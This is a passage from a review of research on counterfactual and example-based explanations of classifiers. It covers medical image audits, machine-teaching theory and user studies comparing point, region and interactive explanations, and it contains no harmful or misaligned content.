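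A generated image may show a plausible difference between sick and healthy lungs but leave out whatever would change the classifier's output, or include too little of it. Before building their final system, Mertes and colleagues considered a GAN that translates between X-rays of healthy lungs and X-rays of pneumonia without any information about the classifier. Its translations changed the classifier's output in only 37.8% of cases, even though the classifier was right about 92% of the time on real X-rays. When they also trained the GAN to change the classifier's output, the figure rose to 94.7%.

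Chiquier and colleagues' videos are designed to teach categories. The edit comes from the difference between the average images of the two species, as a general-purpose image model represents them. When they turned one wild grass into another, the background changed more than the plant did, because one species grows in dry places and the other in humid ones. This reveals a bias in the photographs. A classifier trained on them might well pick up that bias, but only testing the classifier could show whether it had.

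Goyal and colleagues give an example of how people might learn about a classifier's errors. Their classifier mistook a red-winged blackbird for a bronzed cowbird, and the explanation copied in a red wing spot from a photograph of another blackbird. The spot was hard to see in the original photograph, which probably explains the mistake. But in the teaching experiment, people only had to name birds and did not have to predict which ones the classifier would get wrong.

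### Explaining failures in a drawing game

In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) studied errors in ordinary use by showing explanations to 1,150 players of QuickDraw, an online game in which people draw an object and a classifier tries to guess it. When the classifier failed, some players saw "normative" examples, training drawings of the object they had meant to draw. Microsoft's *Image recognition* gives the example of the drawings from which the system learned what an avocado looks like. Other players saw "comparative" examples, similar-looking drawings of other objects.

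All of these were real drawings, so they are typical cases rather than changed examples. The comparative examples partly serve the purpose of counterfactuals, because they suggest what the classifier confused the drawing with. But the normative examples made people feel they understood the system better and rate it as more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinions of the classifier, possibly because they exposed its limitations and surprised people.

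Both measures are ratings, so they don't show which players could better predict the system's next failure. A player who sees ten neat drawings of avocados learns what to draw, while one who sees that their avocado resembled the system's pears learns something about how the system fails, and may think less of it as a result.

Examples can also make errors look reasonable. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments, with 349 people in total, on a classifier of handwritten digits. Participants who saw similar training cases judged the classifier's mistakes to be more correct. They may have better understood why an untidy digit was hard to read, or they may just have been too lenient.

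### Doctors as auditors

Doctors have knowledge that most participants in these experiments lacked, so they can often name what has changed in a medical image and say whether it should affect a diagnosis. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) asked radiologists at a university hospital whether generated changes to chest X-rays were clinically relevant.

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used generated images to audit five AI systems that classify skin lesions. A generative model altered photographs to change the systems' outputs, and physicians described the alterations in medical terms. The systems relied partly on patterns of pigment in the lesion, as dermatologists do. They also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which may depend more on the camera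 than on the patient. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI says the audit gives developers a chance to correct such problems.

This result is more useful than a satisfaction rating because it gives developers something specific to investigate. But the invented animals show why developers should check it. A generator can alter a background slightly when the classifier has no consistent preference about it, and an attentive observer may then report a bias. Developers can easily check colour balance by changing only that in an unaltered photograph and re-running the classifier, but skin texture is harder to isolate.

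Other researchers use generated images mainly to suggest ideas. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review, describes a system by Lang and colleagues that found visible features associated with patients' demographics and illnesses in eye photographs and chest X-rays. Experts then formed hypotheses about these associations. The method was not designed to establish causes, according to the review.

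In 2026, *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* presented MoPaDi, which alters microscope images of tissue. One of its classifiers detects microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair in some tumours. The researchers also gave the altered images to three independent classifiers, whose outputs shifted in the intended direction. This is good evidence that the changes resemble real differences between tumours. It is weaker evidence of what the original classifier relies on, because changing a feature that only that classifier used would not affect the other three. An auditor looking for mistakes specific to one system might be most interested in the altered images that do not shift the other classifiers' outputs.

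Realism raises a similar problem. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a 2025 study of retinal images, ophthalmologists and AI researchers rated how realistic the generated versions looked. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review of explainable AI in medical imaging, stresses that it is difficult to make examples both realistic and clinically relevant. Doctors can learn little from a scan that no patient could have. But if a classifier relies on something absurd, an image that shows this accurately may look absurd too.

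Researchers are still working on better generators. In September 2026, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* compared a new method with GANterfactual and MoPaDi. Far fewer studies test whether doctors can use the images to catch a model's errors.

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) reports one such test, in which two radiologists looked at 240 predictions by a neural network. Some were false positives, in which the network reported a problem that wasn't there. The radiologists saw each prediction once with heatmap-style explanations and once with an animation that turned the X-ray into its counterfactual, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the network was right. Their confidence in correct predictions was 0.15 points higher with the counterfactuals (p = 0.01). Their confidence in false positives, which ought to have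 fallen, was 0.04 points higher (p = 0.57), so there was no sign that the counterfactuals made them more suspicious when the network was wrong.

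## How much can a few examples reveal, and which kinds reveal most?

In theory, a few well-chosen examples can reveal a rule exactly, provided the learner already knows what kind of rule to look for. In experiments, people answer more questions correctly when they can see a range of values than when they see a single value. It is much less clear that any form of example leaves them knowing more about the model once the example is gone.

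### Finding one threshold

Suppose a system approves everyone whose score, on a scale of 0 to 100, reaches some threshold, and a person wants to find that threshold to within one point. If they see randomly chosen cases, only the highest refused score and the lowest approved score help them narrow it down. With *n* cases and every score equally likely, each of those two scores is on average about 100/*n* points from the threshold, so the average gap between them is about 200/*n*. Narrowing that gap to one point takes about 200 cases.

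Someone who can choose which scores to try does much better. They start with 50, and if the system refuses it, they try 75. Each answer halves the range that could contain the threshold, so after seven tries the range is 100/2⁷, or about 0.8 points.

A teacher who already knows the threshold needs only two examples. If it is 62.4, the teacher shows a refusal at 62 and an approval at 63. To locate the threshold to within a tenth of a point, a learner would need about 2,000 random cases or ten questions, but the teacher would still need only two examples. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) use a similar comparison in *An Overview of Machine Teaching* to introduce their field, which studies how to choose examples for a person or machine to learn from. In *Machine Teaching*, Zhu (2015) had defined the problem as finding the best training set when the learning method and target are known, and hoped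 that machine teaching would improve education.

A system that generates counterfactual examples is in the teacher's position, since it can run the model as many times as needed. The refused applicant and the counterfactual example are the two cases on either side of the boundary, but they are seldom close together. An applicant with a debt of 25 who sees an approval at 20 knows only that the limit at their income is between 20 and 25. If the lender adds that 20 is the highest debt it would have accepted, the applicant knows the limit is exactly 20. So people can learn more from a counterfactual presented as the smallest sufficient change than from the same case presented as another customer.

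### Proving that a feature matters

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measured how hard a set of possible rules is to teach. For each rule, they counted the fewest labelled examples that would eliminate all the others. They called the largest of these counts the teaching dimension. The examples have to work for any learner who discards rules that contradict them, which stops the teacher and learner from agreeing on a secret code.

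A result from Goldman and Kearns supports the use of counterfactual examples. Suppose a lender asks five yes-or-no questions and approves only people who answer yes to certain ones. The applicant doesn't know which ones count, so 32 rules are possible. If three of the questions count, four examples are enough to identify the rule. The teacher shows an approved applicant who answered yes to just those three, and then three refused copies of that applicant, each with one yes changed to no. The approved case proves that the other two questions don't matter, and each refused copy proves that one of the three does. Goldman and Kearns show that no smaller set would work. The refused copies are counterfactual examples, and a person who sees only one of them learns only one of the three requirements.

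It can take far more examples to prove that a feature doesn't matter than to prove that it does. Suppose a lender either approves everybody or refuses people from just one of 100 postcodes. A single refusal identifies the rule if the lender refuses one postcode, but if it approves everybody, the teacher has to show an approval from all 100, because any postcode left out could be the exception. For the same reason, a few examples that leave a feature unchanged cannot show that the model ignores it, which is the basis of Wachter and colleagues' warning about race.

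### Lines and boxes

In the original lending case, the rule was 2 × income − 3 × debt ≥ 40. The debt-20 example gives one point on the boundary, and infinitely many lines pass through a point. The example therefore also fits other rules, such as "debt must be at most 20" and "income must exceed debt by at least 30". Of the three rules, an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 would pass only the debt rule, and one with an income of 60 and a debt of 28 would pass only the income-minus-debt rule.

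With the other counterfactual example, an income of 57.5 with the debt still at 25, a reader can work out the trade-off between income and debt. Between the two examples, income rises by 7.5 thousand and debt by 5 thousand, so each extra thousand of debt requires another 1.5 thousand of income. But this works only if the reader knows that the boundary is straight and that both examples lie exactly on it.

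Valid counterfactual examples can mislead a person whose only mistake is to assume that a straight line separates approvals from refusals. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with an income of at least 60 or a debt of at most 15. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 25 could receive two examples, one with the income raised to 60 and one with the debt cut to 15. A straight line through them gives the rule that income must exceed debt by at least 35. Under that rule, someone with an income of 52 and a debt of 16 should be approved, but the lender would refuse them.

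More features also require more examples. A learner needs ten suitably placed boundary points to determine a straight boundary over ten numerical features, unless it makes further assumptions. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that always needs just two examples, one on each side, because it draws the boundary midway between them and at a right angle to the line that joins them, as some classifiers do. A teacher could teach such a classifier the lending rule by pairing the refused applicant with an approved one the same distance past the boundary, with an income of about 54.6 and a debt of about 18.1. A person would probably not infer the same boundary from this pair.

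The learner's habits can even make an accurate example a poor one. Suppose an output is always twice the input, but the learner shrinks its estimate of the multiplier towards zero. Using one common formula with a moderate setting, it would estimate 1.33 from an input of 1 and an output of 2. Zhu and colleagues show that the teacher can correct for this by exaggerating the output to 3, which brings the estimate to exactly 2. An explanation of a real model can't use false outputs, but it could use a more extreme true example. An input of 10 and an output of 20 would bring the estimate to 1.99.

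Goldman and Kearns also proved that teaching a box over *d* features on a grid of whole numbers takes 2 + 2*d* labelled examples: two opposite corners inside the box and one case just outside each side. With four features, that is ten examples, which a single region counterfactual can replace.

However, the box in a region counterfactual usually covers only part of what the model would approve. The lender's box from earlier ran from 49 to 51 in income and from about 17.3 to 19.3 in debt. An applicant with an income of 51 and a debt of 20 is outside it but scores 42 and is approved. Anyone inside the box will be approved, but a person who reads its ranges as the lender's limits will expect too many refusals.

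### What the person already believes

Real people don't start with a neat list of equally likely rules. Bayesian teaching allows for this by choosing examples according to what the learner already believes. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the formula:

P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ | x′) P(x′)

Θ (theta) is the correct conclusion, which the teacher wants the learner to reach, and x is an example the teacher could show. P_L(Θ | x) is the probability the learner would give to Θ after seeing x. P(x) is how likely the teacher was to choose x before considering the learner, and the sum runs over all the available examples. P_T is the resulting probability that the teacher chooses x, and it is higher for examples that would leave the learner more confident in Θ.

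For instance, a refused applicant might be considering three rules and suspect that only debt counts. The table shows how their beliefs would change after each of the two counterfactual examples from the lending case.

| Possible rule | Belief at first | After the debt-20 example | After the income-57.5 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of at most 20 | 60% | 67% | 0% |
| Income of at least 55 | 10% | 0% | 25% |
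| The lender's real rule | 30% | 33% | 75% |

The debt example barely helps because it fits what the applicant already suspected. The income example rules that suspicion out. If the teacher had no initial preference, the formula would select the income example with a probability of 0.75/(0.75 + 0.33), or 69%. For an applicant who began by suspecting income, the percentages would reverse and the debt example would be better. The usual search methods measure distance from the applicant's data and do not use their beliefs, so they would give both people the same example.

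People seem to start by expecting an AI to make the same judgments they would. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) reports that people who had no explanation predicted that an image classifier would label pictures as they would. Examples chosen using a model of this belief weakened it and improved people's predictions. This suggests that the most useful examples are those where the classifier and the person disagree.

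People's prior knowledge also limits what an explanation can teach them beyond how the model decides. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022), Chen, Feng and colleagues distinguish a person's understanding of the model's decision boundary, of the correct boundary for the task, and of where the model goes wrong. They argue that an explanation alone can improve understanding of the model's boundary, but can't improve the other two without some assumption about what the person already knows about the task. For instance, only someone who already knows something about borrowers could use the debt-20 example to question the lender's rule.

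*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) repeats a medical example its authors had used before. Someone checking a scan for prostate cancer needs to know where the prostate is and that dark areas are associated with tumours. This knowledge lets them reject an output that depends on some other part of the image. Otherwise, they could learn what the model responds to but couldn't tell that it was wrong.

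### Ranges against single values

If only the amount of information mattered, region counterfactuals should teach people more than point counterfactuals. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues tested this in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024) with 252 people and a loan classifier that used four features: the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, loan size and loan term. Participants saw 12 refused applications. For each one, half of the groups saw exact values that would have led to approval, such as an income of $854, and the other half saw ranges, such as $412 to $1,013. The explanations appeared as a table, a sentence or marks on number lines.

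The 12 questions were of three kinds. Participants chose which of two changes was more likely to lead to approval, or said neither would help. They predicted the decision on an altered application. They also looked at an approved application and picked the feature most likely to cause a refusal if it changed slightly.

People who saw ranges got 9.24 questions right on average, compared with 5.46 for those who saw single values. The type of counterfactual accounted for about 47% of the variation in scores, a very large effect, and it was significant for all three kinds of question. The style of presentation did not significantly affect scores, and ranges did not take significantly longer to use (p = 0.59).

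The low score for point counterfactuals is as striking as the high score for ranges. People shown point counterfactuals got only about one more question right than they would have by guessing, even though they could look at the counterfactuals while answering. This assumes that a prediction counted as right whenever it was on the correct side, so the three types of question had three, two and four possible answers respectively. With four questions of each type, someone guessing would get 4/3 + 4/2 + 4/4, or about 4.3, right on average.

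Part of the reason is that the questions suited the ranges. To make the questions about small changes, VanNostrand and colleagues moved one value of an approved application close to the end of its approved range. People with the ranges could look for the value nearest its limit, while people with single values had never seen the limits and so had little information to answer with. This fairly shows that ranges contain useful information that single values lack, but not that people who have seen ranges form a better general idea of the model, because every question came with its own explanation.

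Participants' descriptions of their methods fit this reading. Of the 127 people given ranges, 59 said they checked whether the values fell inside them. Of the 125 people given single values, 45 said they looked for values close to the ones in the explanation. One judged whether the numbers were "close enough". This method is risky because an application can be close to the example but on the other side of the boundary, or far from it but on the same side.

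People with ranges also rated their own understanding higher, at 18.3 out of 25 compared with 13.5. Across all participants, people who rated their understanding higher also scored higher, whereas in the insulin study the two were almost unrelated. But because the ranges raised both measures and the analysis combined the two groups, a correlation would appear even if people within each group could not judge how well they were doing.

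Ranges did not help people see why the model behaved as it did. Some explanations included advice to earn less and borrow more, and 69 of the 252 participants said they were confused about why the system had picked particular values. Participants had instructions to ignore their expectations and could earn a bonus for right answers. A real applicant would have no such instructions and might well decide that the advice was a mistake.

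The experiment had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how much either form helped. The same is true of the comparison that VanNostrand and colleagues cite from Bove and colleagues (2023), who also used loan applications. Bove and colleagues found that showing several counterfactual examples as cards improved both objective and self-reported understanding compared with showing one. We would expect this from the geometry, because each additional point on a boundary rules out more of the lines that could pass through it.

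### Ranges and house prices

Röber and colleagues included a group without explanations in their house price experiment. Region counterfactuals, which give ranges, were significantly better than no explanation at one task, and the other types of explanation were not. These results are less favourable to ranges than the abstract suggests when it reports the "superiority" of region counterfactuals over the other types.

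In that task, people saw 20 houses with the AI's prediction and an explanation, and estimated each true price. The region group's errors were smaller than the control group's by about 0.16 standard deviations (p below 0.05). The difference from the control group was 0.12 for point counterfactuals (p = 0.079) and 0.10 for feature importance (p = 0.163). The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, and the region group's advantage of 0.04 over point counterfactuals is too small to establish that ranges are better. The paper also mentions no correction for testing three types of explanation.

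Röber and colleagues count this result as better understanding of the model. But the AI's prediction was on the screen, so people could improve their estimates just by staying closer to it. The region group may have done this, because they also relied on the AI more in a later part of the experiment. Comparing how far each group's estimates were from the AI's prediction would help separate understanding from deference. People may also have used what they already knew about houses to spot predictions that were too high or low, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' argument.

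The groups did not differ in how well they predicted the AI's output for new houses, which is the more direct test of understanding. People had plenty to learn from, since they saw the AI's answer and another explanation after each of these 20 predictions. By the end, they had seen up to 40 explained cases.

People may have learned so little from the ranges because each set of ranges covered only a tiny part of the model's behaviour. The explanations could change seven of the ten features, and each range covered a tenth of a feature's full span. If those seven features varied freely, one set of ranges would contain roughly one ten-millionth of the possible combinations. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, so nobody could have worked out its other predictions from a simple formula. Each explanation also described how the house would have to differ for the AI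 to predict a price 50,000 lower, which is only indirectly useful for predicting the price of a different house.

In the last part, people decided for 30 houses whether to use the AI's estimate or their own. Those who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than the control group when all ten features were visible, but not when the researchers hid three of them. People generally made larger errors on their own, so choosing the AI was often sensible. But Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people trusted the AI for good reasons, because they did not vary its accuracy.

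The researchers randomly assigned each person to one type of explanation, although the abstract describes a within-subjects design, in which the same people would try every type. Everyone did all three tasks, but the comparisons between explanations are between different people, so differences in skill add noise that a true within-subjects design would largely remove. The researchers could therefore have missed a small benefit for predicting the AI.

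### Close or realistic examples

Two further experiments with the alien-feeding game compared kinds of counterfactual example. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, gave some players the closest combination of leaves that would have worked better. Other players saw only combinations from the model's training data, a common way to keep examples plausible. The researchers expected the plausible examples to teach more, because they would help players understand the data better.

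The result was the opposite. Among the 74 players analyzed, the two groups did about equally well for most of the game, but those with the closest examples were ahead in the last two of the 12 rounds, by 0.7 and 1.1 standard deviations. They were no better at identifying which plants mattered. They averaged 2.9 right answers out of five, compared with 3.2 for the other group, which was not a significant difference. Guessing would have given 2.5. The groups also rated the explanations about equally.

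Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a close example is easier to use because it differs less from what the player has just done. That seems likely, but the experiment provides little evidence on whether realism matters. The researchers generated data from every possible combination of leaves and kept a random sample, so the combinations in the sample were no more realistic than those outside it. The "plausible" examples were mainly further from what the player had just done. In lending, by contrast, people would recognise a negative debt as impossible. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that, in teaching generally, artificial examples may look like nonsense to a human student, so a teacher may do better to choose from real ones.

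### Better or worse outcomes

A counterfactual example can also show how things could have gone worse. In *For Better or Worse*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) compared 158 players in four groups. After every two rounds, one group saw combinations that would have produced more aliens, another saw combinations that would have produced fewer, and a third saw one of each. The control group saw only a summary of their own choices.

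From the fourth round, players who saw better combinations were ahead of the control group, which saw none. From the seventh, they were also ahead of players who saw only worse combinations, and from the eighth, they were ahead of the mixed group, which saw both kinds. The mixed group did better than the control group in the last five rounds. Players who saw only worse combinations did not do significantly better than the control group.

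This result makes sense given the players' goal, which was to make the pack grow. They could copy a better combination in the next round, whereas a worse one showed them only what to avoid, and they could avoid it without improving. This would also explain the mixed group's intermediate results, since that group received half as many combinations worth copying. The number of examples alone would not have predicted these differences, because an example just below a player's own result contains about as much information about the model as one just above it, and seeing one of each might be expected to reveal more than seeing two of the same kind.

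Knowledge of the plants followed a different pattern. Players who had seen better combinations gave an average of 6.6 right answers out of ten about which plants did and did not matter, significantly more than the 5.2 from players who had seen worse ones. The control group scored highest, with 6.7, but this doesn't show that they had learned most. Kuhl and colleagues left out people who answered "I do not know", including many in the control group, so the players who remained were probably the ones who knew most. Ratings of the explanations again did not differ significantly.

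### "Even if" examples

An "even if" example changes the input without changing the output. The lender could tell the refused applicant that it would have refused them even if their debt had been 21, since the score would still have been only 37. Combined with the counterfactual example at 20, this shows that the debt limit at that income is between 20 and 21. The two examples are the teacher's ideal pair, one just on each side of the boundary. An "even if" example at a debt of 24 would also be true but would rule out far less.

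Approved applicants may have more use for such examples. Someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 20 could learn that the lender would have approved them even if their debt had been 26. They would then know how much more they could borrow before reapplying. But people may wrongly conclude from them that a feature has no effect. The original applicant would have been refused even if their income had risen from 50 to 57, because their score would have been 39. They could easily infer that income doesn't count, although an income of 57.5 would have been enough.

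People have seen "even if" examples in several experiments, but mostly mixed with other kinds. Hase and Bansal showed students a series of edits that led to a different label, and the edits before the label changed were "even if" examples. Sixt and colleagues showed people rows of images in which an animal changed gradually from one kind to the other, and some of the images in each row were also "even if" examples. Neither experiment can separate the effect of these examples from the effect of those that changed the model's decision.

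Le and colleagues came closest to testing "even if" examples alone, since none of their examples changed the predicted category. But they asked participants only about the model's confidence. They didn't ask them to predict the category of a new case, the task where an "even if" example near the boundary ought to help most.

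## How much effort do the examples demand, and does giving people control help?

A 2026 experiment gave everyone access to the same kind of examples. Letting people steer the search for examples made the task more demanding and frustrating but did not improve test scores. People have learned more from tools that let them change an input themselves and see how the model's output changes, but they also spent longer on those tools and saw more of how the model behaves.

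Changed examples can demand three kinds of effort. A person has to read the explanation and work out what it implies. If the system lets them request more examples or change its settings, exploring those options takes further effort. Then they may have to carry out the change. Someone can read "You would have got the loan with a university degree" in seconds, but getting the degree would take years. Timing people at a screen measures the effort of reading and exploring, while asking which change they would rather make measures how hard they expect it to be to carry out.

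### Who sets the sliders

Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, studied how much effort exploring takes. They gave 64 students of technical subjects half an hour to work out which features affected a classifier's output. The features were named only by letters so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A, B and C affected the output, while D and E were related to each other but did not affect it.

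Participants could pick any of ten cases and press a button to see ten counterfactual examples in a table, with a dash wherever a feature had not changed. They could request new sets as often as they liked. Five sliders controlled how readily the search changed each feature and could exclude a feature altogether. One group had fixed, neutral settings, another had settings that the system randomized before each search, and the third set the sliders themselves.

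| | Fixed | Varied by the system | Set by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Cases selected plus sets requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Seconds per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |

On the test, participants had to say which features mattered, what the model would output for new cases, and which change would reverse its output. All three groups scored above the roughly 4.5 points expected from guessing, so they had learned something. Kölmel and colleagues had expected people to do best when the system varied the settings, but the groups' scores did not differ significantly. With only about 21 people per group, the study could not rule out that user control raised the average score by up to 0.6 points or lowered it by up to 1.2.

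People who set the sliders were significantly more frustrated than either other group, and they explored about twice as much as the group with fixed settings. They excluded features in 33% of the available settings, compared with 14% when the system chose. Kölmel and colleagues think participants did this to simplify the task, but it could also have been a sensible experiment, because excluding features A and B shows whether changing C alone is enough.

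Some of the frustration may have come from the sliders' design. In one place, the paper says a higher setting made a feature less likely to change, but its description of the formula implies the opposite. If participants were given the wrong explanation, the examples would have contradicted it.

The fixed settings may also have been hard to improve on. The search favoured small changes, so it would usually have left D and E alone, since they had no effect on the output. Anyone who noticed the dashes in those columns could work out much of the answer without using the sliders. Control might help more with a model that has dozens of features.

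People with fixed settings reported significantly better understanding than people who could control the settings. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that people who saw less of the system's complexity overestimated how well they understood it. The groups may also have interpreted the question differently, since it asked whether people understood how "the application's algorithm" worked, and those with sliders may have been thinking of the search as well as the classifier.

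### When interaction also brings more information

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, found that interaction improved understanding. They asked 199 people to learn how an algorithm sorted university applicants into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. The algorithm scored each applicant with a weighted sum of 15 attributes, such as test results.

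One group could change an applicant's attributes and watch the decision change, while another browsed 20 fixed profiles. Two more groups had a bar chart that showed how the attributes added up, one in an interactive version and the other in a fixed version. A control group saw only a list of the attributes. Everyone then answered 12 questions about the algorithm. The last column of this table divides each group's gain over the control group by the extra time the group took.

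| Version | Right answers, out of 12 | Minutes | Extra right answers per extra minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.8 | |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.9 | 0.52 |
| Fixed profiles and chart | 6.0 | 7.5 | 0.49 |
| Interactive | 6.9 | 10.0 | 0.44 |
| Interactive and chart | 7.5 | 11.9 | 0.41 |

People learned more with the interactive versions, but not faster. These learning rates are rough estimates, especially for the fixed profiles without a chart, where neither the gain nor the extra time was significant. People also chose how long to spend, so those with fixed profiles may have stopped because they had nothing left to learn from them. In that case, more time would not have helped them catch up.

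Cheng and colleagues report that interaction added 2.06 right answers and 4.75 minutes. Their coefficients suggest that the baseline combined the fixed-profile and control groups. Compared with its own fixed version, each interactive version added 1.5 to 1.8 right answers and a little over four minutes.

The interactive groups also had far more information. They could test as many applicants as they wanted and change one attribute at a time, whereas the fixed profiles were a random selection that could differ in many ways at once. The study therefore partly compared changed examples with typical cases. Cheng and colleagues also describe people using the tools to answer the questions. If the tools stayed open during the test, people with an interactive version could enter some of the applicants and see the decisions.

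More information did not help in a larger set of experiments on decisions. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend or break their bail terms, or to identify someone's profession from a short biography. Some participants used an interactive version that listed the weight of every feature and let them change a defendant's details or delete words from a biography to see how the AI's prediction changed. Others saw only highlights on the features or words that most affected its prediction.

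People in the interactive conditions took 12 minutes and those in the other conditions took 7, but the other conditions included a group that had no AI help and fewer training examples. Each task had 216 people per condition. Interaction did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's decisions or make them less likely to accept the AI's errors, but in the tasks about defendants, people in the interactive conditions rated the AI's help as more useful.

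These results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, because Liu and colleagues measured whether people made correct decisions, not whether they could predict the AI.

Their pilot study with 15 people suggests another reason the tool did not help. Some participants used it only when prompted, while others experimented with it at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." In the main experiments, people with the interactive version were more likely to say that demographic features (age in one dataset, race and sex in the other) had influenced their own predictions. Liu and colleagues suspect that interaction reinforced existing biases, perhaps because people used the tool to check what they already suspected.

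### Examples shaped by the user's choices

In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) let some players shape the examples in a version of the alien-feeding game. Players had a limited budget for choosing leaves from five plants. In two groups, these choices limited the search for a better combination. One group's examples came from DiCE, and the other's came from UFCE, a method that looks for a nearby example within the changes a user will accept. A control group received no explanations.

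Suffian and colleagues analysed data from 70 players. The groups given UFCE and DiCE explanations both identified the relevant plants better and scored higher in the game than the control group. UFCE players also scored higher than DiCE players but were no better at identifying the plants, so the choice of method had no clear effect on what players knew about the model.

Kölmel and colleagues cite this study as showing that counterfactuals improve understanding more when they include user feedback. But both methods used the players' choices, and no group saw examples made without them. The improvement over the control group may have come entirely from seeing counterfactual examples, as in the earlier alien experiments. The comparison between the two methods is also less reliable because Suffian and colleagues excluded 10 of the 36 DiCE players, mostly for inattention, but only 3 of the 23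 UFCE players.

### Controlling the input or controlling the search

These experiments gave people control over different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. In the admissions tool, people changed the input and saw the model's answer. With Kölmel and colleagues' sliders, they changed the instructions for a search, which then selected the inputs they saw.

A refused applicant who enters a debt of 22 learns directly that the lender would still refuse them. An applicant who tells a search to keep debt fixed may see an example with an income of 57.5. To learn the income limit from this example, they have to know that the search looked for the smallest change that doesn't alter debt. If the next search returns a different example, they also have to work out whether the model or the search settings caused the difference.

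This would explain why self-reported understanding rose by about half a point out of 7 with Cheng and colleagues' interactive tools but fell by more than a point when people controlled the sliders.

Another possible explanation is the amount of information people received. People with fixed settings in Kölmel and colleagues' experiment could request as many sets of examples as they wanted, while Cheng and colleagues' fixed group had only 20 profiles. Interaction may help mainly by supplying examples that people would otherwise lack. Researchers could test this by pairing each user of an interactive tool with someone who watches the same sequence of changes but cannot choose them. If both learned equally well, the benefit would come from the examples rather than from control.

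Kölmel and colleagues recommend sensible default settings and short hints about what each adjustment can test. These might have helped the pilot participant who didn't know what to do with the tool, but the researchers did not test them.

### Is the smallest change the easiest?

Search methods usually favour examples close to the original case, on the assumption that a small change is easier to make. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether people facing an imaginary loan refusal would prefer the closest example. The study therefore measured the effort people expected, rather than the effort of actually earning more or repairing a credit score. Drawing time in the sketch experiment did measure actual effort.

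They compared ordinary proximity with a cost that depends on the person:

cost = sum of (weight × size of change ÷ range of the feature)

A higher weight means that the person finds the feature harder to change. With equal weights, the measure is ordinary proximity. For the refused applicant in the lending case, we can leave out the ranges because income and debt use the same units. Cutting debt by 5 thousand is a smaller change than raising income by 7.5 thousand. But if the applicant finds each thousand of debt twice as hard to change as each thousand of income, the weighted changes are 10 for debt and 7.5 for income, so raising income is easier.

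In a pilot study, 20 people chose between pairs of examples. In each pair, one example was closer by ordinary proximity, and the other took less effort according to weights that the researchers had set for everyone. People chose the closer example 63.81% of the time. Proximity therefore often failed to match their preferences, but it did better than the researchers' estimate of what people find difficult. The figure covers only pairs on which the two measures disagreed. If the measures usually agree in ordinary use, the closest example might match people's choices more often.

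In the main study, researchers interviewed 41 people twice, for about an hour each time. In the first interview, each person made 25 choices, which the researchers used to estimate that person's weights. In the second, they chose between a closer example and a personalised one that required less effort according to their own weights. They picked the personalised example 80.2% of the time. This is good evidence that people differ in what they find difficult and that a model can learn some of those differences from earlier choices.

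People also had limits. One refused to consider any credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments. Another thought a pay rise of more than 20% would require a new job. Choudhury and colleagues proposed a model that first discards any example beyond a person's limits and then picks the one rated as the least effort. If the refused applicant could raise their income by no more than 5 thousand, it would pick cutting debt, even though raising income is rated as less effort.

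The full model matched people's choices in 27 of 32 cases (84.37%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 93%. The researchers also designed the model using data from the same study, which they acknowledge may have inflated its accuracy. They describe the result as a 34% improvement on proximity, but proximity's 63.81% came from different people choosing between different pairs. The 80.2% is better evidence for personalised weights because it comes from direct comparisons.

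Personalisation also moves some of the effort earlier, because people have to answer questions about their preferences before the system can suggest a change that suits them. Answering twenty-five comparisons may be worthwhile for someone seeking a mortgage, but probably not for someone who just wants to know why a small purchase was refused. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that applicants could state their limits instead, which would take less work.

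They also tested whether rounded numbers are easier to use, such as an income of $5,500 instead of $5,257.29. People chose the rounded version about half the time, and mostly said they based their choice on how easy the change would be or what they would gain from it. Rounding may make an explanation slightly easier to read, but it did not noticeably affect which change people preferred.

### What people like in an example

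Quality ratings don't consistently follow proximity either. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, participants rated 85 examples about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all the examples, neither the size of the change nor the number of changed features correlated above 0.1 with a combined quality rating.

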